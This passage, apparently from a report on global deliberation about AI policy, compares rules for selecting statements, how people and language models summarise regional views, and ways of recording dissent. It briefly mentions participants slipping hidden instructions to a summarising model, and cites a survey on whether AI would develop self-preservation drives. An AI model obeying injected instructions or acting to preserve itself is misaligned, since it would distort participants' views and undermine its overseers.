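Opinion groups can bring such people together. *Opinion Groups*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, says there is no single right way to find them. In the Uber consultation, the two dimensions of the map captured only about 28% of the variation in votes. Polis looks for at most five groups, so ten regions cannot each have their own. The software may also absorb a small region with a distinctive view on two or three statements into a larger group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns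 that k-means can also put people in groups whose centre is far from their views, and suggests methods designed to treat them more fairly.

Organisers can calculate bridging scores across both opinion groups and regions, then look closely at any statement whose rank differs a lot between the two. If the opinion groups agree on a statement but the regions disagree, it probably concerns something that governments will argue about.

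### Strategic voting

Participants who know the rule may vote tactically, because bridging rewards a group for rejecting popular statements. If all 200 participants in South voted against T and U, the products for both would fall below 0.01 and S would come first. Under pooled support, the same tactic would leave S in last place. With opinion groups, coordinated accounts could also form their own group and gain a veto. Fixed regions with verified participants would limit the damage to one region.

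Proportional rules reward a different tactic. A participant who likes both S and U, and expects U to be chosen anyway, can withhold approval from U to appear unrepresented and improve the chances of S. If too many people do this, U may not be chosen. When a language model generates the list, a participant might also submit hidden instructions to the model instead of an opinion.

Researchers have only begun to study these problems. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which develops ways for groups to block collective decisions, assumes that people vote honestly. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) tested a published rule for selecting arguments in about 17,000 simulated runs. The rule placed a range of reasons near the top of the list, and its advantage grew when up to a quarter of voters coordinated. But when measured only by how many reasons the full list covered, the rule was indistinguishable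 from a random draw.

### Matching the rule to the message

Pooled support is good enough for a quick overview of what participants liked. Bridging suits a joint declaration, whose readers want to know what people in every region could accept. Proportional selection is better for negotiators and AI developers who need to know which objections to expect.

A global report can combine bridging and proportional selection. With ten places, organisers could fill five with the statements that best bridge the regions, then fill the other five proportionally from the remaining statements. In the example, U would take a bridging place, and S, with 450 supporters, would probably get a proportional one. The organisers should announce the procedure before voting begins and print the two lists under separate headings, so that readers don't mistake the common ground for the full range of opinion.

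## Writing the global summary, by hand and with language models

A list of selected statements keeps participants' own words, but governments usually receive a continuous text. Whoever writes it decides which views are similar enough to merge, which reasons to include and which qualifications to drop.

### From group notes to a declaration

The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly published their session plans in the *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, so outsiders can follow the assembly's declaration from draft to draft. In each small group, a notetaker recorded what members said on an online whiteboard with automatic translation, then passed the main points to the editors. The editors arranged the points from all the groups into "distinct streams of consensus". Editors doing this can easily drop a point that only one group raised, because it belongs to no stream.

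Members saw a first draft on 23 October, two days after the last discussion that fed into it. They commented on it that day and on a second draft three days later. On 29 October they could ask questions about a third draft but could no longer change it. On 30 October they voted yes, no or abstain on each statement and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. Every statement won a majority, and the assembly presented the text to the Glasgow climate summit on 1 November.

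Members sent their votes to the facilitator by private message. This probably made it easier to object, since politeness had kept much of the disagreement out of the discussions. But many members saw the facilitator as a teacher and relied on a host or interpreter to take part, so their votes were less private than they seem.

After the summit, members added to the text. For one session they split into groups by preferred topic: nine groups on education, six on the energy transition and five on monitoring and enforcement. Members who joined an education group therefore had less say over the energy clauses at that stage, even if they had strong views on fossil fuels. The members approved the final version on 18 December.

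### What happened to the objections

The procedure served dissenters best on 26 October. The editors had collected the groups' minority views under the heading "Consolidated Dissent". Facilitators went through each section of the draft with their group, then presented the objections to it and asked why people might feel this way and whether the objections changed anyone's mind. Each group had only four to six people, so most members would not otherwise have heard these arguments.

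The table compares four of the objections with the seven statements in the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*.

| Objection presented on 26 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| Rich countries should not carry the burden alone, and some developing countries have high emissions | Responsibility should depend on "capabilities and historical contributions" |
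| The Universal Declaration of Human Rights should not include a right to a clean environment | It must include this right |
| "Mother Earth" is emotionally manipulative, and "nature" would be better | Uses "Nature" |
| There are enough environmental laws already, and a new law against ecocide (severe destruction of nature) is no good unless enforced | The law must protect nature from ecocide |

The editors clearly made the requested change in response to only one objection, the one to a word, and even then they may have had other reasons. The interim version partly addressed the objection about ecocide with a call for the new crime to be "firmly enforced alongside existing environmental protection laws". The short final statement leaves this out.

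A majority is entitled to reject an objection, but someone who reads only the seven statements can't tell that anyone objected, because the dissenting opinions are in a separate explanatory note. The texts presented to the groups listed five numbered arguments against the new human right, but not how many people held each view or where they lived. One argument was that countries have different priorities, such as the right to development. A negotiator would want to know whether that argument came from one member or from most of the African members.

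Western editors were not the obvious cause of these losses, since 60% of the editors and 85% of the notetakers came from outside Europe and North America, according to Curato and colleagues. The evaluators found more fault with the stages before editing, where interpreters shortened speeches and notetakers had to work from what was left. Some facilitators did not know how members' statements would feed into the declaration, so they could hardly tell members which points to spell out.

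Groups also discussed the details too little. Curato and colleagues observed that members did not look closely at how a law against ecocide would work, and justified it with principles few people would oppose, such as fairness. Editors can easily summarize agreement on principles, but disagreements between regions often start with details, such as which mines would have to close.

Members who worked through an interpreter also had less time to think. In November, facilitators asked them to compare the summit's results with their declaration, using an automatically translated spreadsheet. One English speaker called this unfair to colleagues who were seeing the material for the first time, and the facilitator let the group answer later by text message. People likewise need time with a draft in their own language before their consent to it means much.

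### Merging national lists

The European Citizens' Consultations of 2009 had to merge results from whole countries rather than small groups. Citizens met in each of the 27 countries then in the EU and drew up recommendations. The organisers combined those that overlapped, and participants across the EU voted for the 15 that would go forward.

Each step can remove a national position in a different way. Suppose one country recommends more doctors for remote islands and ten others recommend better health care. Combining these produces a recommendation that all eleven countries can support, but it no longer mentions the islands. If the organisers keep the island recommendation separate, it needs votes from people whose countries have no remote islands. With 15 places for 27 countries, at least 12 countries could not have had a recommendation that came from them alone.

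Organisers can make such losses visible by publishing a table that shows whether each national recommendation was kept, merged (and into what) or dropped. With one row per recommendation, even ten recommendations from each of 27 countries would fill only a few pages.

### How well language models summarise opinions

Language models can read thousands of contributions in minutes, which no team of editors could do. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The dataset contains written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and the effect of AI on people's lives.

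Five of the models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, wrote down their own view and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used DeliberationJudge to score all 18 models from 0 to 1, where a difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the five-point scale. The best model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.622 (a rating of about 4.0), and the worst, a very small one, scored 0.550 (about 3.4). Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

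To see how minority opinions fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and AI. They identified minorities in two ways:

- **By asking people.** Participants who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans counted as a minority. All the models represented them less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 for AI.
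- **By comparing texts.** Software converted each opinion into numbers that reflect its meaning, then flagged the most unusual ones. The average gap was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI.

The researchers repeated the second test on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036. For groups of the same size picked at random, the gap was 0.001, so the small number of minority opinions can't explain the result. The gap varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the small variation suggests organisers can't solve the problem just by choosing a stronger model.

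An average gap of 0.036 is only about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale. It could mean that summaries represent most minority opinions slightly less well, or that they represent most of them properly and omit a few. The second would matter much more to the people whose opinions are omitted.

The scores are also predictions, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. DeliberationJudge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own, where 1 would be a perfect match. When five models were ranked by how well they represented people's views, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the human one. With only five models, chance would produce a match at least that close about one time in six. The judge may also be worse at recognising an unusual view in a summary, which would exaggerate the gap.

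When the researchers tested two models with 500 and 1,000 opinions, an opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. This result does not support the common worry that a model might favour the opinions it reads first, although the paper's introduction lists "order bias" among its findings. The researchers did not test lists grouped by region.

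### Unusual opinions and regional minorities

The two ways of finding minorities overlapped by less than 10% in the people they identified. Some of those who felt they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary things, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs and needed more data. The software flagged one person who thought tariffs were good for conversations about race and another who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A national summary can fairly leave out the comment about kombucha.

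A regional minority position is different because many people share it. The software compares each opinion with its 20 nearest neighbours and flags those unusually far from the others. If 100 people in one region make the same argument, their opinions are one another's nearest neighbours, so the software will probably flag none of them. The study therefore shows that models tend to neglect unusual opinions, but provides little evidence about how they treat a position that is common in one region and rare elsewhere.

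It also can't show what gets lost between languages or countries, because all the participants were in the United States. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to support large-scale deliberation, but warn that minority views are often underrepresented in both training texts and summaries. They also cite evidence that models lean towards Western cultural values. Both problems would probably increase the losses in a worldwide consultation, though we can't tell from either finding by how much.

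Organisers could measure this themselves by asking participants at every site to rate from 1 to 5 how well the draft summary represents their view, then comparing average ratings by region and language. Participants could also rate an anchoring vignette, here an invented summary of an invented debate, to show whether people in different regions use the scale the same way.

The study did not include summaries written by people, so it doesn't show that human editors would treat minorities better. An experiment by Google DeepMind did compare summaries written by people with those written by a language model.

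### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group write a statement that its members can all support. It works in five steps:

1. Each member writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A vote-counting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
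5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and ranks revised versions.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an experiment in which 5,734 UK residents discussed divisive subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants preferred machine-written statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, fairer and more informative. Their views also moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator.

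The revised statements included criticisms from the minority, but people who changed their minds were more likely to move towards the majority's position. The majority may have had better arguments, or people in the minority may have given way once they saw a well-written statement of what the others thought.

The counting rule offers a minority little protection. The Schulze method compares candidate statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one by a majority always wins. Suppose a group of five must choose between a statement of the majority's view and a longer version that adds the fifth member's objection. If the other four slightly prefer the shorter version, it wins, however strongly the fifth member dislikes it. The objection gets in only if at least two of the four are willing to include it. British participants often seem to have been willing, but people may be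 less generous when the objection is an accusation against their own country.

For this reason the machine is better suited to drafting a common position than to summarising a whole debate. If organisers gave it the views of one delegate from each of five regions, it would produce a statement that most of the delegates could accept. A region that disagreed with the other four would depend on their goodwill, as it would in a vote.

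Another objection is that using AI may discourage people from taking part. Sharoff also describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. The effect was strongest among people sceptical of AI, who are some of the people organisers most need to hear from in a consultation on AI policy. Checking the summary later cannot recover the views of people who stayed away. Organisers who use a model for the summary could reduce the problem by promising in the invitation that people will read every contribution and approve the text.

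### Predicting what people would say

The Habermas Machine predicts participants' rankings, and DeliberationJudge predicts their ratings. Generative social choice, which builds a list of representative statements, also relies on predicted ratings. All three use a model in place of participants for part of the process, because participants don't have time to rate hundreds of drafts.

General-purpose models are not very good at predicting how a person will judge a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave such models a person's written opinion and the summaries that person had judged, and asked for the same judgments. Even with the written opinion, the models' judgments never correlated above 0.4 with the person's own on any of the four criteria. Part of the mismatch is probably noise in the human ratings, since two people with the same opinion can rate a summary differently.

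It is riskier to give a model only a description, such as "a 50-year-old farmer in Kenya", and ask it to answer as that person. In 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When a model answered as a member of a group, it often sounded more like an outsider's idea of the group than like its members. Its answers also varied less than the members' answers did. Simulated participants can therefore misrepresent a region's main view and hide disagreements within the region.

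Organisers will be most tempted to simulate participants where real ones are scarce or expensive to reach. Models have probably also seen the least text from those places, so their errors are likely to be largest there and hardest for organisers to notice. Predictions are safer when organisers use them to narrow a hundred drafts to three, which people from every region then read and judge.

### Checking a draft region by region

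A few checks can catch many of these losses, whether a person or a model writes the summary. They work best if the organisers summarise each region separately before anyone writes the global text. Each regional summary should list the positions people took, how many people took each one and why. The organisers can then compare the global draft with the regional summaries to see what it leaves out.

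Regional summaries can still lose a concern that only a few people in each region share. Regional writers should therefore include a list of rare positions, so that someone can add up how many people hold each one across regions.

The next check is to **trace every claim** in the draft back to the regional summaries, and from there to notes or votes. Suppose participants in the three invented regions (500 in North, 300 in East and 200 in South) say what worries them most about AI in hospitals. The draft says, "People in all three regions worry mainly about wrong diagnoses. Some also mentioned language problems and dependence on foreign suppliers." Someone who traced the first claim would find it false for South, where only 20% gave that answer.

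Tracing finds false claims in the draft but not positions the draft leaves out. To find those, the organisers can **score coverage** by checking the draft for each position in the regional summaries. A position scores 1 if the draft states it properly, 0.5 if the draft mentions it without saying who holds it or why, and 0 if it is missing.

| Region | Main worry | Share of participants | In the draft | Score |
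|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Wrong diagnoses | 70% | Stated | 1 |
| North | Less time with human staff | 20% | Missing | 0 |
| East | Wrong diagnoses | 60% | Stated | 1 |
| East | Systems that misunderstand local languages | 30% | Mentioned | 0.5 |
| South | Foreign suppliers that could cut hospitals off | 70% | Mentioned | 0.5 |
| South | Wrong diagnoses | 20% | Stated | 1 |

The remaining 10% in each region had no clear answer. A region's coverage is the average of its scores, weighted by the shares. For South, this is (70 × 0.5 + 20 × 1) / 90, or 61%. Coverage is 78% in North and 83% in East. For all participants together it is 76%, which looks acceptable but hides the low coverage in South.

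The organisers could correct the draft by writing, "Wrong diagnoses were the main worry in North and East. In South, 70% worried most about foreign suppliers, which could cut hospitals off, and 20% about wrong diagnoses. Some people also mentioned language problems." This would raise South's coverage to 100%. The draft would still omit the 100 people in North who worried about losing time with human staff. The organisers should therefore list every position that scores 0, with the number of people who hold it, and decide openly which ones to leave out.

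Two people should score the draft independently, at least one of them from the region concerned, because people can disagree about whether a sentence states a position properly. A model such as DeliberationJudge could do a first pass, but it was trained on Americans' ratings and may not work as well for opinions from Nigeria or Indonesia.

If a model writes the draft, the organisers should also **shuffle the input** by running the model several times with the regions in a different order each time. The DeliberationBank results suggest that order may not matter much, but the test takes little effort and also reveals random variation. If South's worry about suppliers appears in only four drafts out of ten, whether it reaches the published summary depends on chance, and an editor should add it by hand.

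Finally, the organisers should **let each site correct the draft**. Sites need a translation and time to discuss it, which takes longer than the few days between drafts in 2021. They may also need simpler language. Sharoff reports that iDem, an EU-funded project for groups including migrants and people with intellectual disabilities, found that 92% to 96% of sentences in sample documents from the European Parliament and the UN needed simplifying. Language models can help simplify the draft, but someone should compare the result with the original, because a model that shortens a sentence may remove a condition that a region had insisted on.

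A site's organisers may correct the draft in favour of their own majority, so people who held the local minority view should see the draft too. Sites may also ask for more space than a short summary has room for. The editors can set a word limit for each region in advance and publish the corrections they refused, with a reason for each.

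## Recording disagreement in the final document

Some participants will still disagree with the global text after every site has corrected it, and organisers have to decide how much of that disagreement to show readers. A separate note, such as the 2021 Global Assembly's, is easy to miss. Organisers have at least five ways to record dissent.

| Form | How many disagree | Where they live | Why they disagree |
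|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share beside each recommendation | Yes | Only with a breakdown by site | No |
| Supermajority threshold | Only an upper limit | No | No |
| Minority report | Only if it counts its supporters | Only if they mention it | Yes |
| Reservation attached by region | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Map of positions with reasons | Yes | Only with a breakdown by site | Yes |

### Vote shares and thresholds

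Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted on abortion by secret ballot in 2017 and published the count for each question. On the most contested one, 64% wanted abortion to be legal without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The questions were different, but the published counts had given politicians a fair idea of how much opposition to expect. They did not record the opponents' reasons.

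A supermajority threshold keeps a recommendation out of the report unless a large share of members, such as 75% or 80%, support it. The Dutch National Citizens' Climate Council gave its government 23 proposals, 13 of which had more than 75% support, according to IO+'s *Citizens climate assembly a test of political will to cooperate*. If the council had included only those 13, it would have left out the other ten and the evidence that members disagreed about them.

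Australian citizens' juries often aim for 80% agreement. In 2016, about 350 jurors in South Australia considered whether the state should store nuclear waste from other countries. Two-thirds opposed the idea under any circumstances, and one-third supported pursuing it under certain conditions. A strict 80% threshold would have prevented the jury from reporting any position on the main question, but the jury reported both positions. The state's premier then proposed a referendum, but dropped the idea of storing the waste in 2017.

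A threshold for overall support is a poor way to protect regions. In the invented consultation, where South has 200 of the 1,000 participants, a proposal could pass an 80% threshold even if everyone in South rejected it. The rule that chatbots must say they are not human would fail the same threshold, although 65% of people in every region support it. Organisers who want to protect regions should require a majority in each one.

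Some organisers also use high thresholds to defend small assemblies. With 100 randomly chosen members, the margin of error is about 10 points, so 60% support is enough to suggest a majority in the population. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) examines this defence alongside several problems with such samples, including low acceptance rates. A high threshold does little to correct these problems. If people who dislike a policy tend to decline the invitation, even 90% support among those who accept is weak evidence of support in the population.

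Whatever the rule, a document that reports "consensus" should also give the percentage who agreed, because the word can cover very different levels of agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, lists several findings under that heading. In one, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while in another only 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation.

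### Minority reports

A minority report lets people who lost a vote explain their position in their own words. Oregon tried this in 2010 with its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of 24 citizens studied a ballot measure for several days. Supporters and opponents on the panel wrote separate statements, and the state printed both in its voters' pamphlet, with the number of panellists behind each.

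In Oregon, 21 panellists opposed longer minimum prison sentences and three supported them, while 13 supported medical marijuana dispensaries and 11 opposed them. Voters then sided with the minority both times, approving the sentences and rejecting the dispensaries. This doesn't show that the minority statements persuaded anyone, since most voters probably never read them. But a pamphlet with only the majority's view would have left out the position that most voters took.

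Oregon's dissenters were all in one room. In a multi-country deliberation, the organisers could instead invite everyone who voted against a recommendation to a joint online session with interpreters after the final vote, let them write one page, and count how many sign it. They also need a rule for which groups qualify. They could offer a page to any group with 5% of all participants, which would help scattered minorities, or a majority at any one site, which would help small regions.

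### Regional reservations and maps of positions

The idea of a reservation comes from treaties, which states can sometimes join while exempting themselves from a particular clause. It fits a citizens' assembly less well, because members speak for themselves and not for their region. World Wide Views came close to recording reservations in 2015, when its editors named Russia and Iran as exceptions next to the global result on fossil fuel exploration. But the editors chose to do this, and participants had no right to require it. The editors also reported the exception only as a number, without the reasons behind it.

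If most participants at a site reject a recommendation, organisers could give them the right to publish a two-sentence dissent directly beneath it. The organisers should also print the site's vote, so that readers can see the minority there.

A map of positions gives each view its own description, size and reasons, without making one of them the main text. The 2023 report of France's citizens' convention on the end of life came close to this. About three-quarters of the convention's 184 members favoured legalising some form of assisted dying, and just under a quarter were opposed. The report set out both groups' arguments and the different models that supporters preferred. The government later drafted a bill to legalise assisted dying, but members of parliament could read the opponents' case in the same document as the majority's.

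Mapping three positions on each of 20 recommendations requires 60 descriptions, so organisers probably have to save maps for the few questions that divide people most.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

A report that lists only votes and objections can make people seem further apart than they are. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can keep their different values, beliefs and preferences and still reach what they call meta-consensus. It has three parts:

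- **Normative:** people accept that the values on each side are legitimate, even if they rank them differently.
- **Epistemic:** people accept that the competing beliefs about the facts are credible.
- **Preference:** people agree on which options are worth considering and on how the options relate to one another.

The last part can make a vote easier to interpret. Suppose three equally large groups must decide whether AI developers may publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The options are free release, release after independent testing, and no release. One group prefers them in that order. Another prefers testing, then no release, then free release. A third wants no release but would take free release over testing, because it thinks testing would give a few approved companies a monopoly. When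 the options are compared in pairs, free release beats testing, testing beats no release, and no release beats free release, each by two groups to one, so no option beats both of the others.

If the third group saw the question as a matter of how strict to be, it would put testing second, and testing would beat both alternatives. Agreement on what the choice is about can therefore produce a clear result without anyone changing their favourite option. But the worry about monopoly is a real argument, and if a facilitator persuades the group to drop it so that the options fit on a single scale of strictness, the organisers have discarded part of the group's position to reach meta-consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer call for close attention to how people reach such agreement.

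Experts already have some meta-consensus on this question. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without the new model. Experts disagree about how large that risk is, but the facts on each side are less controversial. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that open models benefit people with fewer resources, but that developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

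Suppose the three invented regions vote as follows:

| | Free release | Release after testing | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (500) | 50 | 350 | 100 |
| East (300) | 45 | 195 | 60 |
| South (200) | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Total (1,000) | 215 | 605 | 180 |

The global report could put it this way:

> Participants in every region saw both protection from misuse and independence from foreign companies as legitimate aims. They agreed that developers cannot recall published weights and that local developers can adapt them. They disagreed about how much harm publication adds. Given three options, 60.5% of participants chose release after independent testing, but in the South region 60% chose free release.

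The organisers need evidence for the first sentence, because without it an editor could declare that everyone respects everyone else's values. The organisers could ask each participant whether they still consider the aim they ranked lower reasonable, and report the answers by region.

In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) add a test of inter-subjective rationality, which roughly means that people who share values and beliefs should also tend to make similar choices. If participants in North and South gave the same answers about risk and independence but still voted differently, the record would probably be missing a reason, and the organisers should ask participants for it.

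### How scientific bodies handle dissent

Expert panels have more experience than citizens' assemblies in writing a single text for governments, and their rules show what can go wrong. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the evidence, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The aim is agreement on every line, though governments that disagree can have their views recorded. When delegates settle an objection by softening a sentence, readers see neither the original sentence nor who objected. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

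The UN's seventh Global Environment Outlook, written by 287 scientists from 82 countries, was the first in the series to be published without a summary for policymakers. The United States had stayed away from earlier meetings, then joined by teleconference at the end to say it could not agree with most of the report. Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia also objected, according to The Energy Mix's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (2026). The scientists refused to change their findings. The United Kingdom then declared that "science is not negotiable" in a statement on behalf of 28 other countries.

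A rule allowing reservations might have saved the summary, with a few countries' names and objections printed in it. But that version might have carried less weight, because governments value these summaries as proof that they all accept the science.

The International AI Safety Report started with a different rule. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the first edition, gives an academic chair the final say on the content, so no member of the advisory panel can block the report. Members, who are nominated by governments and international bodies, may have their remaining objections noted in footnotes or an appendix.

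*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes the views of only one panel member. Ciarán Seoighe, nominated by Ireland, thought the tone was so negative that it could undermine the report's effect on policymakers. Seoighe also asked for future editions to cover effects on society, such as those on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

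The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns such as human rights largely to other bodies. The 2026 table of contents has no section for differing views. The 2024 procedures applied only to the first two publications, so readers can't tell whether the panel now agrees or its members can no longer record differing views. Bengio and colleagues do acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", and they report disagreements in the research. For example, some economists expect new work to replace what AI automates, while others expect employment and wages to fall considerably.

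The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI but did not specify how they should adopt a report or record dissent. Before that, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an advisory council that could change the wording of a report, and if necessary approve it, by a two-thirds majority. The UN chose to give the panel more independence, and its *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

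The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026, about three months after the panel first met. A disclaimer describes the content as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point, but it does not identify any point on which members differed.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They want it to state publicly what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to publish a record of its discussions. They are right that it smoothed over disagreements between members, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) does report disagreements in the research. The forecasts it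 reports for AI's economic effects range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

The panel's forecasts of AI's effect on US productivity also show where the disagreement lies. Forecasters disagreed almost as much when they assumed the same rate of AI progress as when they did not. They were divided mainly over how the labour market would absorb AI, and much less over how fast AI would advance. A policymaker can learn more from knowing the source of the disagreement than from the range of forecasts alone.

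### The case against publishing dissent

Some organisers worry that published dissent weakens a report's message. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led its coverage of the 2024 interim report with the experts' differences rather than the risks they agreed on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) avoids this by design. It aims to summarise agreement among researchers, and its conclusion mentions "some points of disagreement" without naming them.

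A short list of shared priorities can be useful, provided readers know that its compilers looked only for agreement. Policymakers can also handle a record of disagreement. Even diplomats acknowledge their differences in public, as the co-chairs of the first UN Global Dialogue did over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If a recommendation would lose its force once readers learned that 40% opposed it, leaving out that opposition misleads them.

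**Selective quotation** is harder to prevent. A lobbyist can quote a minority report by 3% of participants as what "citizens" think. Organisers can begin every dissenting text with the number of people who support it, so that anyone who omits the number has to cut the sentence. This will not stop a determined lobbyist. But if organisers leave dissent out, lobbyists can present the omission as proof of a cover-up, and the organisers have no published figure to answer with.

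Another fear is that dissent will turn into a veto. People who know they can publish an objection may be less willing to compromise, and may threaten to object unless others change the text. The environment report suggests that requiring consensus is the larger danger, since a few governments could stop the whole summary. On the AI safety report, objectors could only add a note, and one of about 30 panel members did so. That is a single case, and experts may be more restrained than governments. Organisers can also reduce bargaining by accepting dissent entries only after the final vote.

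No procedure will satisfy a government that rejects the body itself. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the UN panel partly because of what it called the "nontransparent way" its members were chosen.

The most serious objection is that publishing dissent can expose participants to repressive governments. Many countries had only one member in the 2021 Global Assembly, so an entry such as "one member, from Egypt" would identify that person. Publishing results can also expose a larger group if all the members from a country reject its government's position. A distinctive story can identify someone even without a name or country.

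In such cases safety should come before a complete record. Organisers can use secret ballots, paraphrase people's reasons and replace the country with a wider region when a group has fewer than, say, ten members. They also need to check that readers can't work out a missing figure by subtracting the other countries' figures from the total. Participants should see the entry before publication and be able to remove their location or withdraw the entry. The drawback is that a government can then deny that any of its citizens disagreed.

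### A template for one dissent entry

An entry needs to be short enough to print beneath the recommendation it disputes. The example below is for the 215 people who wanted free release of AI models. The last field takes the most work, because the organisers have to go back to the dissenters after the vote, but it may be the most useful for a negotiator. If the 130 people who said they would accept testing on certain conditions meant it, support for testing would rise from 60.5% to 73.5%. Ninety of them are in South, where support would rise from 30% to 75%. People don't always do what they say they would, so the organisers should present this as an offer worth exploring and leave the recorded vote unchanged.

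| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation disputed | Developers may publish the weights of the most capable AI models only after independent testing. |
| Who disagrees | Participants who want developers to be free to publish without a test. Many in South use models that local developers have adapted. |
| How many | 215 of 1,000 participants (21.5%) |
| Where | 120 of 200 in South, where this is the majority view; 50 of 500 in North; 45 of 300 in East |
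| On what ground | 150 expect testers in rich countries to delay or block models that local developers need. 65 think publication adds little risk. |
| What would change their view | 130 of the 150 would accept testing if South had its own testing centre and every test had a 60-day limit. Most of the 65 would want evidence that published weights had made a serious attack possible. |

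## What multi-country deliberations on AI found and how companies used them

AI companies have consulted people in many countries since 2023, and their reports show how much regional disagreement remains in practice. The table lists the main consultations, along with one by Anthropic that covered only the United States.

| Exercise | Participants | Results by country | Who chose the topics | What the company says it did |
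|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Yes, for every proposal | Meta, with Stanford | Added notifications, set an approach to chatbot memory, chose a neutral default |
| Meta forum on AI agents, 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Not in Meta's summary | Meta, with Stanford | Names no product change |
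| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Not in the public summaries | Six companies, with Stanford | Names no product change |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | About 1,000 in around 70 countries | By region, mostly in words | Collective Intelligence Project and partners | Not a company exercise, but its findings fed into the industry-wide forum |
| OpenAI's consultation, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | No | OpenAI | Adopted some changes to its rules, declined or postponed others |
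| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 in the United States | One country only | Participants wrote the statements | Trained an experimental model and later added one principle |

### The 2023 forum in four countries

Over a weekend in October 2023, participants in four countries discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Meta selected the countries, all of which have many Meta users, and the polling firm YouGov recruited a separate sample in each. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the event as four independent deliberations. Participants met in small groups by video, put questions to experts and rated the proposals in surveys before and after. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating.

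The control group makes it possible to separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Chang and colleagues report this figure for 36 ratings in each of the four countries. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Deliberation sometimes moved countries in opposite directions. One proposal would let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person. Relative to the control groups, support for it fell by 0.73 points in Brazil and rose by 0.45 in Germany, so averaging the two would show little effect.

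Some differences between countries were large even after deliberation.

| Share in favour after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a person's online activity to personalise answers | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| The same, with the person's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |
| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | 77% | 51% | 48% | 58% |
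| Design chatbots to be human-like | 48% | 40% | 54% | 43% |
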